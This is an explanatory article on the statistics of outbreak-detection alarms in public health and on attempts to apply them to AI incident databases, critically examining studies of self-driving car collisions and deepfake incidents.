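The first formula uses the variation expected in a district that averages 20 calls, so it assumes that the excess is real. It is the right one for putting an error bar on the number of cases. The second suits an alarm better, because a false alarm by definition happens when there is no outbreak. When the count is above the baseline, the first formula always gives the lower value, so a threshold of 3 is harder to reach with the first formula than with the second.

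The choice of formula can also change a ranking. Suppose one district has an exact baseline of 1 call and gets 6, while another has an exact baseline of 100 and gets 125. The first formula gives 2.0 and 2.2, which ranks the larger district first. The second gives 5.0 and 2.5, which reverses the order. The Poisson probabilities support the second ranking, because the smaller district would get six or more calls about once in 1,700 times, and the larger would get 125 or more roughly once in 100. A ranking like the one in Buenos Aires may therefore place small districts too low.

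Even the 4.4 overstates how rare the 20 calls are. A value that high would occur about 1 in 185,000 times in a normal distribution, but small counts are not normally distributed, because they can't go below zero but can occasionally be very high. A negative binomial distribution with the same mean and variance, which allows for this and for extra variation, puts the chance at about 1 in 1,400. If the background calls were overdispersed, with a variance three times their mean, the significance would fall from 4.4 to 2.9. This is why newer versions of Farrington's method set a probability and find the matching count, instead of using a fixed number of standard deviations.

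### What happens after 49,000 tests

An agency that checked each of Buenos Aires Province's 135 districts daily would run 49,275 tests a year. If there were never an outbreak, the days were independent and the significance followed a normal distribution, a threshold of 2 standard errors would give about 1,100 false alarms a year, and a threshold of 3 would give 66. With a threshold of 3, there would be a false alarm in at least one district about one day in six.

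To get down to one false alarm a year, the agency would need a threshold of about 4.1, but then it would miss more outbreaks. If an outbreak typically produces an excess of 3 standard errors, it will exceed a threshold of 3 on about half of its days and a threshold of 4.1 on only about one in seven.

When counts on neighbouring days are related, or when the agency uses overlapping two-day totals, the average number of false alarms stays the same, but they come in runs. A run can look like convincing evidence of an outbreak, even when Wednesday's alarm partly repeats Tuesday's false one.

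A ranking has a similar problem, because some district always comes first. If cases were steady in all 135 districts and the significance of each slope followed a standard normal distribution, the highest of the 135 values would still average about 2.6. An official who sends a team to the top district every morning would therefore send one even when cases were steady everywhere.

One remedy is to require more than one high count. The English COVID-19 system rated a local authority red if at least two of the last 14 days were above the 99% limit, or if at least 12 were above the expected count. Assuming days are independent and equally likely to be above or below the expected count, about 5 of the 316 authorities would be red by chance on any given day. If one day above the limit had been enough, about 40 would be red by chance. The system rated authorities with one day above the limit amber,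 along with those where 10 or 11 days were above the expected count, so about 60 would be amber by chance.

The number of tests grows quickly when an agency divides its data. A monitor of AI incidents that divided its reports by 20 products, 10 kinds of harm and 50 countries would do 10,000 tests per run. At a threshold of 3, it would raise about 13 false alarms per run even if every baseline were correct, and many of the counts would be so small that the normal distribution wouldn't apply.

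### How many alarms are real?

A false-alarm rate of 1% means that the system raises an alarm on 1% of days without an outbreak, not that 99% of alarms are real. If outbreaks are rare, those days far outnumber outbreak days, so even a 1% rate can produce more false alarms than real ones.

Suppose there is an outbreak on 1 district-day in 1,000, and the system detects 70% of those days and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 district-days, 100 have an outbreak and 70 of them raise an alarm. The other 99,900 are quiet, but 999 of them raise an alarm too. Only 70 of the 1,069 alarms are real, or about 6.5%. In general, if p is the share of days with an outbreak:

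share of alarms that are real = (sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p))

If the agency could halve the false-alarm rate without losing sensitivity (the share of outbreak days that raise an alarm), the share of alarms that are real would nearly double, to 12%. The rarity of outbreaks may also help explain why so few counts above the English limits led to public health action.

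The same formula shows why simulations can make alarms look too reliable. In Bédubourg and Le Strat's simulations, 58% of the improved Farrington method's alarms were real, but 6.2% of weeks had an outbreak. If only 1 week in 1,000 had an outbreak, and sensitivity and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, only about 2% of the alarms would be real.

Published false-alarm rates aren't always comparable either. *DESA* (2025), a software package that looks for epidemics in school absences, calculates the rate for a school year by dividing the number of false alerts by that number plus one, provided a true alert also occurred. Three false alerts in a year of 200 school days give a rate of 75% by this definition, and about 1.5% by the usual one.

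There is a way to include the rarity of outbreaks in the calculation itself. Andersson, Faverjon and colleagues (2014), in *Using Bayes' Rule to Define the Value of Evidence from Syndromic Surveillance*, start from the odds of an outbreak before anyone sees the count and multiply them by the value of the evidence:

value of evidence = probability of this count in an outbreak ÷ probability of this count without one

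In the example above, the alarm has a value of 70% ÷ 1%, or 70. It raises the odds from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 14, which is the same 6.5% probability.

Andersson and colleagues tried this on reports of French horses with neurological symptoms, to which they added simulated outbreaks of West Nile virus. Mosquitoes spread the virus, so an outbreak in winter is unlikely. Five reports in a winter week put the odds of an outbreak at about 1 to 50, while five in a June week put them at about even, mostly because the starting odds were higher in June.

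The value of the evidence also depends on the expected size of an outbreak, which an ordinary threshold ignores. If a region expects 5 cases a week and gets 10, the count is evidence for an outbreak of a disease that usually adds about 10 cases, but evidence against an outbreak of one that usually adds 30, because a real outbreak would probably have produced more cases. For a new disease, or a new kind of harm from AI, both the starting odds and the expected size may be little more than guesses. Writing the guesses down is still useful, since anyone who treats an alarm as probably real is already guessing the starting odds.

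### What the threshold controls

A significance threshold fixes how often alarms occur on quiet days, provided the model of quiet days is right, but not how many outbreaks the system detects. *Getting started with outbreak detection* (Höhle, Riebler and Paul, 2007) applied Farrington's method with the same nominal error rate to ten simulated series and 14 real ones from Germany. The false-alarm rate was about 2% for the simulated series and 3% for the real ones, but the share of outbreak weeks that raised an alarm was 84% for the simulated series and 20% for the real ones.

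A high count also doesn't show what caused it. Burkom and colleagues list several reasons why counts jump without any change in health: a new hospital joins the network, staff start to code diagnoses differently, or more people become eligible for insurance. The excess in these cases is real, so no threshold will reliably screen it out. Even a count 10 standard errors above the baseline, too high to plausibly be chance, could be due to a new hospital.

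Dividing the count by a measure of overall activity can remove the effects of some of these causes. If all visits double because a hospital joined, the share of visits for breathing problems may hardly change. In simulations by Burkom and colleagues, dividing by total visits usually gave the best detection among the denominators they tried. Dividing by a series barely related to the complaint made detection worse than using the plain count.

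Adjusting for a sensible denominator can also distort an alarm. Simms and colleagues at first adjusted COVID-19 cases for the number of tests. In March 2021, English secondary schools began regular rapid testing, which added many mostly negative tests and lowered the expected share of positives. When testing fell back about a week later, the share of positives rose and more local authorities turned red. Simms and colleagues removed the adjustment, and one example authority went from red to green with the same number of cases.

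In *A statistical algorithm for outbreak detection in multisite settings*, Duchemin, Noufaily and Hocine (2023) call an unusual count an "aberration" and say it signals an outbreak only if further investigation shows that it matters for health. A sudden excess of complaints about a chatbot would be an aberration in the same sense.

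## How much earlier were such alarms, and how often were they wrong?

Alarms from unconfirmed reports are worth checking only if they come early enough and are real often enough. In studies that test a method on old data, the alarms often come about a week before laboratory reports. Results from systems in daily use are less encouraging, though they depend heavily on what an agency counts as a real alarm.

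### A week earlier than what?

When people in Sweden call the 1177 helpline about their symptoms, a nurse records one main reason for each call. In *Time series anomaly detection in helpline call trends for early detection*, Hashemi, Dietler and colleagues (2025) counted adults' calls about cough, fever and breathing difficulties in 18 of the country's 21 regions in early 2020. An alarm required the day's calls to be at least 1.8 times the average of the previous seven days. They also had to exceed the calls of a week earlier, by a factor of about 2.8 for a single day or a smaller factor if the rise had lasted several days.

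The first alarm in each region came a median of 7 days before the first confirmed case in someone infected in Sweden. If travellers infected abroad count too, the median lead shrinks to half a day, and in half of the regions the alarm came on the same day as the first confirmed case or later. Sweden was then testing mainly travel-related suspected cases and people who sought hospital care, so laboratories were slow to find people infected in Sweden, and the 7-day lead is partly a result of that restricted testing. The lead is still useful, because tests are often scarce when a new disease arrives.

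The cause of the extra calls is less clear. Influenza was going round at the same time, and worried people phone more. Five of the 18 regions had their first alarm on 11 March, the day the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. In the northern region of Norrbotten the alarm came 15 days before the first confirmed case, and Hashemi and colleagues accept that it may have been false. They give no false-alarm rate, so we can't tell how often the same rule would raise an alarm in an ordinary winter.

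del Re, Palla and colleagues (2025), in *Data from Emergency Medical Service Activities*, used a method much closer to the one in Buenos Aires. They took 742,852 emergency calls about breathing and heart problems in Lombardy, Italy, from 2015 to 2022. They fitted the baseline, a trend with a yearly wave, to months before the pandemic with little influenza and no heat waves, and subtracted it from each day's calls.

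In the pandemic years, the excess calls had a correlation of 0.82 with excess deaths on the same day and 0.88 with excess deaths six days later. Before the pandemic, when the peaks were mostly due to influenza, the highest correlation was 0.67, at a lag of two days. These correlations are good evidence that the calls left after subtracting the background reflect something real. They don't show that the calls would have given six days' warning, because people die some days after a diagnosis, and calls that precede deaths by six days may not precede test results at all. Del Re and colleagues also didn't set a threshold for raising an alarm, so there were no true or false alarms to count.

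A Dutch study had better dates for comparison, because it used two outbreaks of Legionnaires' disease for which the day of the official warning was known. In *Syndromic Surveillance for Local Outbreaks of Lower-Respiratory Infections*, van den Wijngaard, van Asten and colleagues (2010) searched 290,762 hospital admissions from 1999 to 2006 for places and periods with unusually many lung infections. Their method would have raised an alarm two days before the 1999 warning, when 188 people fell ill after a flower show, and three days after the 2006 warning, when a cooling tower in Amsterdam infected 30.

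Over the whole period the method found 35 clusters, or about five a year. Apart from the two outbreaks, 21 coincided with local influenza or another common respiratory virus, and one was a clerical error in which a single patient appeared under 28 identifiers. The remaining 11 had no likely explanation. Some of these may have been outbreaks that everyone missed, but others were probably due to chance, because van den Wijngaard and colleagues set the threshold so that chance alone would produce about one alarm a year.

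For stomach illness, the reported lead times are often longer. *Syndromic surveillance systems to detect outbreaks of gastroenteritis in high-income countries* (Mutawalli, Dyda and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies. Sales of over-the-counter medicines rose about two weeks before hospital diagnoses in an American study and before family doctors' reports in a French one. In Sweden, web searches were two to three weeks ahead of laboratory results. A Canadian study found no clear relation between sales of stomach medicines and outbreaks.

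### The false alarms that come with an early one

Merlo, Crea and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting early signals of COVID-19 outbreaks in 2020 in small areas*, measured false alarms in census units of about 150 people in the Lombardy provinces of Cremona and Mantua. They monitored eight weekly counts, including emergency calls, emergency room visits, chest X-rays and prescriptions, and an excess in any one of them raised an alarm. They dated the start of an outbreak to the first week with at least two confirmed cases, or at least five in the second half of 2020, when tests were easier to get. They counted an alarm as early if it came in the two weeks before the outbreak began.

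In Cremona, the method detected 70% of outbreaks early and raised false alarms in about 20% of quiet weeks. But if alarms came at random in 20% of weeks, 36% of outbreaks would have at least one in the two weeks beforehand, so about half of the 70% could be due to chance. Cremona also had 1,682 census units, so a 20% rate means more than 300 false alarms in a quiet week.

Merlo and colleagues then tried the method on Mantua, whose data they had not used to choose among the eight counts. Only one of their two algorithms reached 70% there, and only in the first half of the year, with a false-alarm rate of 25%. They don't think the method is ready for routine use.

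The eight counts varied widely in usefulness. Emergency calls for breathing problems or infections were about five times as likely to raise an alarm shortly before an outbreak as in a quiet week. Prescriptions were often less likely to raise one before an outbreak than in a quiet week, so they added mostly false alarms.

Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025) had more success combining data in *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection*. Their method, LRTrend, estimates how fast a count has grown over a recent period, such as three weeks, and raises an alarm if the growth is unusually fast. They tested it on 12 kinds of American COVID-19 data from January 2021 to June 2022. To identify when the disease was really spreading faster, they smoothed hospital admissions, confirmed cases and insurance claims with full hindsight, and found 488 upswings in 152 regions.

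At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the same three sources detected 80–95% of the upswings, with an average delay of less than two weeks. Indirect sources of middling quality, such as visits to doctors for COVID-like symptoms, detected 30–50%. The weakest sources, which included symptoms reported in a Facebook survey, typically detected less than 20%, with a delay of over a month, counting each missed upswing as a 60-day delay. Combining the four weakest sources improved detection by an average of 50% over the best of them alone.

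The three best sources had an unfair advantage because they were also used to define the upswings they were meant to detect. But when Lyu and colleagues defined upswings by hospital admissions alone, confirmed cases and insurance claims still did well. By 2021 Americans could get tests fairly easily, and an agency with plentiful test results may not detect upswings much sooner by also tracking unconfirmed symptoms. Sweden, by contrast, had few test results in March 2020.

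### Outbreaks added by computer

Real outbreaks with known starting dates are rare, so many researchers add simulated ones to real counts. Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007), in *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, did this with daily counts from nine emergency departments in the Seattle area. They simulated 310 outbreaks, with 5 to 50 extra cases over 1 to 32 days, and started each on 183 different dates. They tested six algorithms, setting each one's threshold so that it raised an alarm on 1% of days with no added cases.

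C1, C2 and C3 detected 34–39% of the outbreaks, and two weighted moving averages detected 41% and 45%. The best method, at 54%, was a regression on three years of data that allowed for weekday, month, holidays and a trend.

The size of the outbreak relative to the usual count mattered more than the choice of algorithm. The regression detected 85% of outbreaks when the usual count was 2 a day but only 28% when it was 60. For influenza-like illness, with a usual count of 35, it detected a one-day doubling 84% of the time and 20 extra cases 46% of the time. Some of the successes were luck, since if alarms occur at random on 1% of days, at least one will fall within a 32-day outbreak about 27% of the time.

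Simulated outbreaks added to data from the Solomon Islands gave a similar result. *Epidemic surveillance in a low resource setting* reports that the national system detected about 41% of very large rises and 12% of small ones. Its false-alarm rate was 11%, so its alarms for small rises were hardly better than chance.

In most such simulations, the background behaves much as it did in the past. Arnold and Ferrari (2025), in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals*, varied the background. They simulated measles in a population where other illnesses cause a similar rash and the test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. They tested how well statistics such as the variance of the counts distinguished a population approaching an epidemic from one that wasn't. The best statistic ranked such a pair correctly about 72% of the time when the background was large but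 steady. When an equally large background came in waves, like an epidemic of rubella, this fell to at most 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Why old data make a method look better

The Swedish study counted calls about cough, fever and breathing difficulties because we now know these are symptoms of COVID-19. Nurses on the helpline choose from about 190 reasons for a call. In January 2020, an analyst who didn't know what was coming would have had to monitor all of them in 18 regions, or about 3,400 series. If each series had a 1% chance of a false alarm each day, there would be about 34 false alarms a day, any of which might have looked like a new disease.

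The analyst also knows when to look for an alarm. An alarm in late February 2020 looks like an early warning because an epidemic followed, but the same alarm in February 2019 would have been a false one. A study that reports only the first alarm before a known outbreak leaves out such false alarms.

Researchers often choose alarm thresholds after seeing the outbreak they want to detect, and the method then does worse elsewhere, as in Mantua. Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from web searches, is the best-known example of a method that fitted past data well and later became inaccurate.

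Old data are also more complete than what an agency has on the day. The Dutch study used discharge diagnoses and assumed that doctors would have made similar ones on admission. The regional databases that Merlo and colleagues used in Lombardy become available about two months after a patient's visit or prescription. That delay would cancel a two-week lead, although Merlo and colleagues expect faster transmission to solve this.

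Eight of the ten studies that Mutawalli and colleagues reviewed used only past data, and most did not report how health officials responded. *Utility of emergency call centre, dispatch and ambulance data for syndromic surveillance* found that only two of 12 studies that tried to detect outbreaks or unusual counts from such data gave error rates. In one of the two, from New York, certain types of emergency call identified 58% of patients with influenza-like illness, but only 22% of those calls were for patients who had it.

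Live tests of outbreak alarms are hard to score because often nobody knows when cases actually rose. Simms and colleagues ran daily COVID-19 alarms for 316 English local authorities but could not calculate sensitivity, false-alarm rate or lead time, because they had no independent record of when cases had risen.

### Three years of alarms in New York

New York City is an exception, because its health department could compare its alarms with outbreaks it knew about from other sources. Since November 2001, emergency departments have sent the department a daily list of the previous day's patients and their complaints. In *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City*, Balter, Weiss and colleagues reviewed all 236 alarms for vomiting or diarrhoea up to August 2004.

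Of these, 98 were for the whole city, and 73 of the 98 came during the yearly epidemics of norovirus and rotavirus. Another citywide rise in diarrhoea, after the blackout of August 2003, was probably real. The other 138 alarms were for patients clustered by hospital or home postcode, and investigators linked none of them to an outbreak. In the same period the department investigated 49 gastrointestinal outbreaks that it had learned of in other ways, none of which the alarm system had detected.

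That doesn't prove all 138 local alarms were false. Staff left written records of only 20 of 236 investigations. By the time they rang a hospital, the patients had usually gone home, and few had given samples. After one citywide alarm in February 2004, the department sent 20 sampling kits to clinics and got samples from ten children. Four tested positive for norovirus, but the results arrived on 24 March, more than five weeks after the alarm.

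The system's failure to detect 49 outbreaks is harder to excuse, though no alarm threshold could have caught 36 of them, because few or no patients went to an emergency department. One of the other 13 was at a school, where 150 children fell ill and 65 went to the same hospital. That hospital wasn't part of the system, but one of its doctors phoned the health department the same day.

Balter and colleagues later added the hospital's data to see what would have happened. The system would have raised an alarm for six cases of diarrhoea in the school's postcode, where it expected 0.2, but staff would probably have ignored it because 24 of the 138 earlier local alarms had involved more excess cases. A separate analysis of schoolchildren would have given a much clearer alarm, but running such analyses for four age groups and three combinations of symptoms would have added 296 alarms a year.

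### What counts as a real alarm?

In a live system at reception centres for asylum seekers in Austria, 26 of 405 unusual counts (6.4%) led to an alert, according to *A Syndrome-Based Surveillance System for Infectious Diseases Among Asylum Seekers*. *A cost-effectiveness analysis of three components of a syndromic surveillance system* describes a trial in two rural areas of China with 40 alarms and five confirmed outbreaks in 15 months. Four of the five outbreaks came from one primary school, which had no false alarms. The other area had 36 alarms and one outbreak.

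The share of alarms that were real can depend heavily on what counts as real. In 2013, Yemen's early warning system sent 2,075 alerts by text message. *Assessment of electronic disease early warning system for improved disease surveillance* reports that staff verified 1,561 of them (75%) as true, but only six (0.3% of all alerts) turned out to be outbreaks.

A meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention*, estimates the average share of true alerts at 36% (95% confidence interval 14% to 66%). The highest values, 72% to 95%, come from text-message systems like Yemen's. Because the definitions behind these figures differ so much, an agency can't learn much about its own alarms from the average.

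Alarms can also be judged by whether they led to public health action, but what counts as action varies just as much. In England, about 0.8% of counts above the limit led to action. In Ontario, *Evaluation of the ability of standardized supports to improve public health response* found that 946 of 1,969 alerts about respiratory illness, or 48%, led to action. The Ontario figure includes any action that staff wrote in their logbooks, so the two percentages probably depend more on record-keeping than on the alarms.

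Alarms can still be wrong when every case is confirmed. *Automatic Outbreak Detection Algorithm versus Electronic Reporting System* tested German software that used reports of identified infections. About 76% of the software's norovirus alarms matched a reported outbreak, compared with only 6% of its alarms for *Campylobacter*, a common cause of food poisoning. There were 4,309 reported norovirus outbreaks in the two years studied and 118 *Campylobacter* outbreaks, which probably explains much of the difference.

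### Is it worth the cost?

Sceptics usually object to the work that alarms create rather than the price of the software. Balter and colleagues write that unusual numbers of visits were technically easy to detect, but that it was hard to decide what to do about them. Someone has to ring the hospital, read the records and perhaps collect samples. To avoid this work, staff often waited to see whether the excess continued the next day, which used up part of the time the alarm was supposed to save. Even when an alarm reflected a real outbreak, it didn't identify the cause, and for norovirus the department could do little except remind people to wash their hands and stay at home when ill.

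They also argue that a good doctor will often notice an outbreak first, as in the New York school outbreak. The Seattle simulations support this, since the algorithms were best at detecting sudden large jumps. Jackson and colleagues point out that clinicians are most likely to spot these outbreaks themselves, and that the algorithms usually missed the slow or moderate rises, where an agency most needs help.

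Supporters can reply that a doctor sees patients at only one hospital. In Milwaukee in 1993, a parasite in the water supply made an estimated 403,000 people ill, but most people with diarrhoea don't see a doctor, and few doctors tested for the parasite. The health department found out from reports of widespread absences and soaring sales of diarrhoea medicine. Later studies of such outbreaks suggest that monitoring sales or similar data could have shown the rise in illness weeks earlier. New York had no outbreak of this kind during the three years, so we can't tell from its record whether the system would have caught one. An alarm for rare disasters may be worth having even if it does nothing useful for years, but those years without a disaster make its value very hard to measure.

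The more common defence is that these systems are useful for more than early detection. Once an agency knows that influenza or norovirus has arrived, daily counts show how large the epidemic is, where it is spreading and when it has peaked. *Evaluation of the Connecticut Hospital Emergency Department Syndromic Surveillance System* reports that such data have not been useful for detecting stomach outbreaks early but have helped to follow seasonal norovirus. New York has kept its system and, according to *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*, the practice has since spread to subjects such as injuries, infected tattoos and the effects of pollen.

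These uses are less demanding. A weekly curve can be helpful even if it would make a poor alarm, because nobody has to use it to decide each morning whether to send a team. The 0.88 correlation in Lombardy is better evidence for this kind of monitoring than for early warning.

Agencies also use the counts for reassurance. *The potential impact of media reporting in syndromic surveillance* lists identifying the "absence of impact" of a possible threat as part of the English service's purpose. Balter and colleagues criticize the alarms but say the New York system was reassuring during the 2001 anthrax attacks and the 2004 Republican convention, when officials could see that emergency departments were not filling up with unexplained illness. The Tokyo city government combined several kinds of surveillance at the Tokyo Olympics, and *Multisource surveillance conducted by the Tokyo Metropolitan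 Government* (Sugishita, Somura and colleagues, 2023) reports that no case under its system required a response.

A day without an alarm is stronger evidence against the kinds of outbreak the system is likely to detect. In New York, it was fairly good evidence against a large citywide rise in emergency visits, but almost none against an outbreak in one school or restaurant, because the system had raised no alarm for any of the 49 local outbreaks the department knew about.

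## What happened when these methods were tried on AI incident databases?

Researchers can rarely check an alarm about AI harms against a second, more reliable record. Self-driving cars in California are an exception, because any company that tests them on public roads there must report each collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with entries in the AI Incident Database. Abraham and Chen's co-authors include Mylius, whose work on such a framework Booth had reported, and McGregor, who founded the database.

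### Six phases

Abraham and colleagues try to judge how far a type of harm has developed, rather than look for single weeks with unusually high counts, because they think officials should respond differently to a new, rare problem than to one that is spreading or has become routine. They use a rule that assigns each month to one of six phases, based on a score and a trend. The score is the month's count minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. The trend is the slope over three months.

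| Phase | Meaning | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| No Evidenced Occurrence | No known incidents | No incidents that month |
| Rare Occurrence | Occasional incidents, few for the amount of use | Low score, rising |
| Rapid Expansion and Unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use | Any score, rising |
| Endemic and Unmitigated | A steady, high rate without effective controls | High score, not rising |
| Endemic and Mitigated | Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm | Middling score, not rising |
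| Rare and Mitigated | Few and mild incidents, with controls that work | Low score, not rising |

The number of reports depends on how much a system is used and how likely incidents are to be reported, as well as on the rate of harm. Abraham and colleagues try to correct for the other factors to isolate the rate. First, they count incidents by the date of the event and scale up recent months to include incidents that haven't reached the database yet, a form of nowcasting. They then divide by a measure of use, such as miles driven. Finally, they estimate how incidents rise and fall with media attention, measured by Google searches, and keep only the part that attention doesn't explain.

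For self-driving cars, they skipped the last step because they judged bursts of coverage after fatal crashes too short to matter. They had monthly mileage only from December 2020 to November 2024, so the phases for earlier years are based on counts not adjusted for how far the cars drove.

### News reports against mandatory reports

The database held 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, and 57% of months had none. With so few incidents, the phases mean little. One incident puts a month about 0.4 standard deviations above average, which can be enough to classify the problem as "endemic". Abraham and colleagues give 0.3 as the limit for a high score, which would make such a month "unmitigated", but their published totals match a limit of 0.5, which would make it "mitigated". Neither rare phase can occur, because only months without incidents score below average, and those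 months automatically go into the first phase.

The comparison with the DMV covers 85 months by the paper's count, but the dates it gives, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. The database had between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the DMV had up to 22 collisions. Their correlation was 0.123, so one series accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Allowing for a two-month lag between collisions and news reports raised the correlation to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant, so slow reporting doesn't explain the mismatch.

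Abraham and colleagues then applied the phase rules to each series separately. The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, or 13 of 85, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

This makes the database look somewhat worse than it is. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, so the rules put those months in the No Evidenced Occurrence phase. The DMV series never entered that phase, because companies reported at least one collision every month, so the two could not match in those 46 months. They matched in 13 of the other 39 months, or a third.

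The low correlation is harder to explain, although small counts do limit it. If collisions averaged 9 a month with a standard deviation of 5, and journalists reported one in 12 at random, the correlation would be only about 0.45, because the monthly news count would depend heavily on which collisions journalists happened to notice. But with a true correlation of 0.45, a value as low as the observed 0.123 would be very rare in 85 months of data. News reports therefore tracked collisions less closely than even a small random sample would.

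Some of the mismatch is because the two records cover different things. The 75 incidents include some outside California and some that involve Tesla cars, which a human driver has to supervise. One concerns the navigation app Waze and a wildfire. A comparison limited to the same companies and state would have been fairer to the database, but Abraham and colleagues don't report one.

Still, they found a case where the news-based record moved in the wrong direction. Cruise suspended its robotaxis in October 2023 after one of them hit and dragged a pedestrian. In the DMV record, Cruise's collisions fell from 6–8 a month to almost none. In the news-based record, the average score for all self-driving cars rose by 0.37 standard deviations over the next six months, because the accident attracted so much coverage. The rise wasn't statistically significant, but anyone watching only the news-based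 record couldn't have told that a large source of collisions had disappeared.

They also searched both series for changepoints, which are dates when the average level shifts. Their algorithm, PELT, adds a changepoint only if it improves the fit by more than a fixed penalty. It found three in the news series and five in the DMV series, with February 2021 and November 2024 appearing in both. These two matches could be coincidence. All the dates are multiples of five months apart, which suggests that the software tried only every fifth month. With 16 possible dates, at least two matches would occur by chance about one time in five.

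From December 2020 to November 2024, the database recorded 39 incidents while companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The count stayed roughly flat and the rate fell slightly. Abraham and colleagues suggest that more driving, rather than greater danger, accounts for the number of incidents. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak, since a trend that large would appear about 27% of the time even if the rate hadn't changed. The calculation also divides incidents from several states by miles driven only in California.

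### Would experts do better?

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistics alone can't determine the phase and a panel of experts should declare it, using the database and the models as evidence. Experts would know where each company operates and which ones are expanding, which a monthly count doesn't show. Such declarations are also in demand. A post on the database's own blog in 2026 called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later a Guardian headline attributed a similar conclusion to a "study".

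To show how an expert might work, they read the database entries themselves. They left out Tesla and noted that almost all the remaining incidents happened in California. They then picked out three events: Waymo's first California incident, in February 2016; a Cruise crash with several injuries in June 2022, which they took as a sign of Cruise's expansion; and the Cruise accident of October 2023. They write that they identified two of the most important changepoints in the DMV record this way, apparently those of December 2021 and August 2023.

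Abraham and colleagues say they deliberately used only the database for the expert reading, but they describe no blinding to the mandatory data. They had analysed the DMV reports for the same study and knew what had happened to Cruise. They also gave the expert reading no kappa or other score that would allow a comparison with the algorithm. The two dates are six months and two months later than the changepoints they are supposed to match. About three-quarters of all months in the period lie within six months of one of the five DMV changepoints, so a date chosen at random would often have done as well.

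The reading also depends on assuming that companies don't make their cars more dangerous, so that incidents grow only with the miles driven. That may be true on average, but an expert who assumes it can't discover that a software update has made the cars more dangerous, which is when an alarm would be most useful. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they identified changes in deployment, not in the underlying risk.

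Their case for experts is therefore reasonable, but it has not yet been properly tested. A good test would be to have several experts declare a phase every few months, before the mandatory reports for that period come out, and then calculate the same kappa. Running the test on past periods would be difficult, because nearly everyone who knows about self-driving cars has heard of the Cruise accident.

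### Deepfakes since March 2022

Deepfakes have no mandatory record, and nobody knows how many people make. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. As a stand-in for exposure, they counted the stars (a kind of public bookmark) that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight programs for faking faces or voices, and let each star lose half its weight every two years. They then fitted:

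log(expected incidents) = a + b × time + c × time² + d × search interest + log(exposure)

Search interest is how often people looked up "deepfake" on Google. Abraham and colleagues define risk as the logarithm of the ratio of actual to expected incidents, converted to standard deviations from its average over the whole period.

PELT found a break in March 2022. Risk was below the mean for the 60 months before the break and averaged 0.43 standard deviations above it for the 43 months after. The researchers defined an outbreak as a risk of at least 2 standard deviations or a steep rise, and anything else above 0.14 as endemic. They concluded that deepfakes had gone straight from dormant to endemic, with no month past the outbreak threshold, and had stayed endemic. The raw count did not surge until 2023, so if they are right, the correction revealed the change about a year sooner.

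The database records far more deepfake incidents than it used to, with an average of 0.2 to 0.3 a month before the break and 6.5 after it. Abraham and colleagues also varied many settings and found a low period followed by a higher one each time. The more specific conclusions are less certain.

The March 2022 date for the break depends on the settings used. In one of their checks, with the same two-year half-life for stars, the break comes in September 2021. When they let the algorithm divide the series into five parts instead of three, the main jump comes in January 2023, about when the raw count surged. They associate March 2022 with the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but their own list of programs describes Roop as the trigger of a viral explosion in 2023. PELT also used the whole series, including years of later data, to find the break. The database averaged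 only 0.7 deepfake incidents a month from October 2021 to December 2022, so an analyst at the time would have had very little to notice.

Abraham and colleagues found no outbreak largely because they assigned phases using the average of each long period, not the value for each month. An average over 43 months can easily be 0.43 even if some months are far higher. They mention that a single case, the fake images of Taylor Swift in January 2024, can multiply public attention tenfold. The averages don't show whether any month passed 2 standard deviations.

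It's also unclear whether the harm has receded since. In the five-part version, estimated risk from February to September 2025 was back to 0.05, almost exactly average, although the database was recording 13.2 incidents a month, more than ever. The estimate fell because the programs had collected many more stars. If stars measure exposure well, each unit of use had become less harmful, but stars may have grown faster than use. The original six-phase rules label the whole period since March 2022 as mitigated. Abraham and colleagues chose "unmitigated" instead because nobody had shown that any measure reduced deepfake risk overall. Their choice may be right, but it is a judgement, and it reverses the label that matters most to a regulator.

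Correcting for media attention may remove some of the real increase in deepfakes. One standard deviation more search interest was associated with 88% more incidents, though this could be chance (p = 0.121). Part of this association may arise because attention leads journalists to report more deepfakes, but people also search for deepfakes more when there are more of them.

Abraham and colleagues also compared risk in the three months before and after each of 22 laws, policies and other measures. Risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok changed its rules in August 2020, which they take as evidence that action by platforms can work. But the database was then recording about one deepfake incident every three to five months, far too few to judge a policy over three months. The average count rose slightly from July 2020, from 0.2 to 0.3 a month, so the fall in risk came from the model's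 expected values, not from fewer incidents.

### Separate trends for harm and exposure

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) set a more modest goal. They compare only two periods, usually two years, and ask whether harm grew faster than exposure. Mylius and McGregor co-wrote both papers, so the two are not independent attempts.

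An analyst first writes a question in a fixed form, asking how many risk events occur in each period among certain subjects with a certain opportunity for harm. They then estimate harm and exposure separately, preferably from an authoritative source, or otherwise by combining partial sources or asking experts. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should abstain.

The category depends on the trends in exposure and in harm per unit of exposure. A problem is Escalating if both rise, Mitigating if exposure rises but harm per unit falls, Concentrating if exposure falls but harm per unit rises, and Receding if both fall. Cases too uncertain to classify are labeled Unclassifiable.

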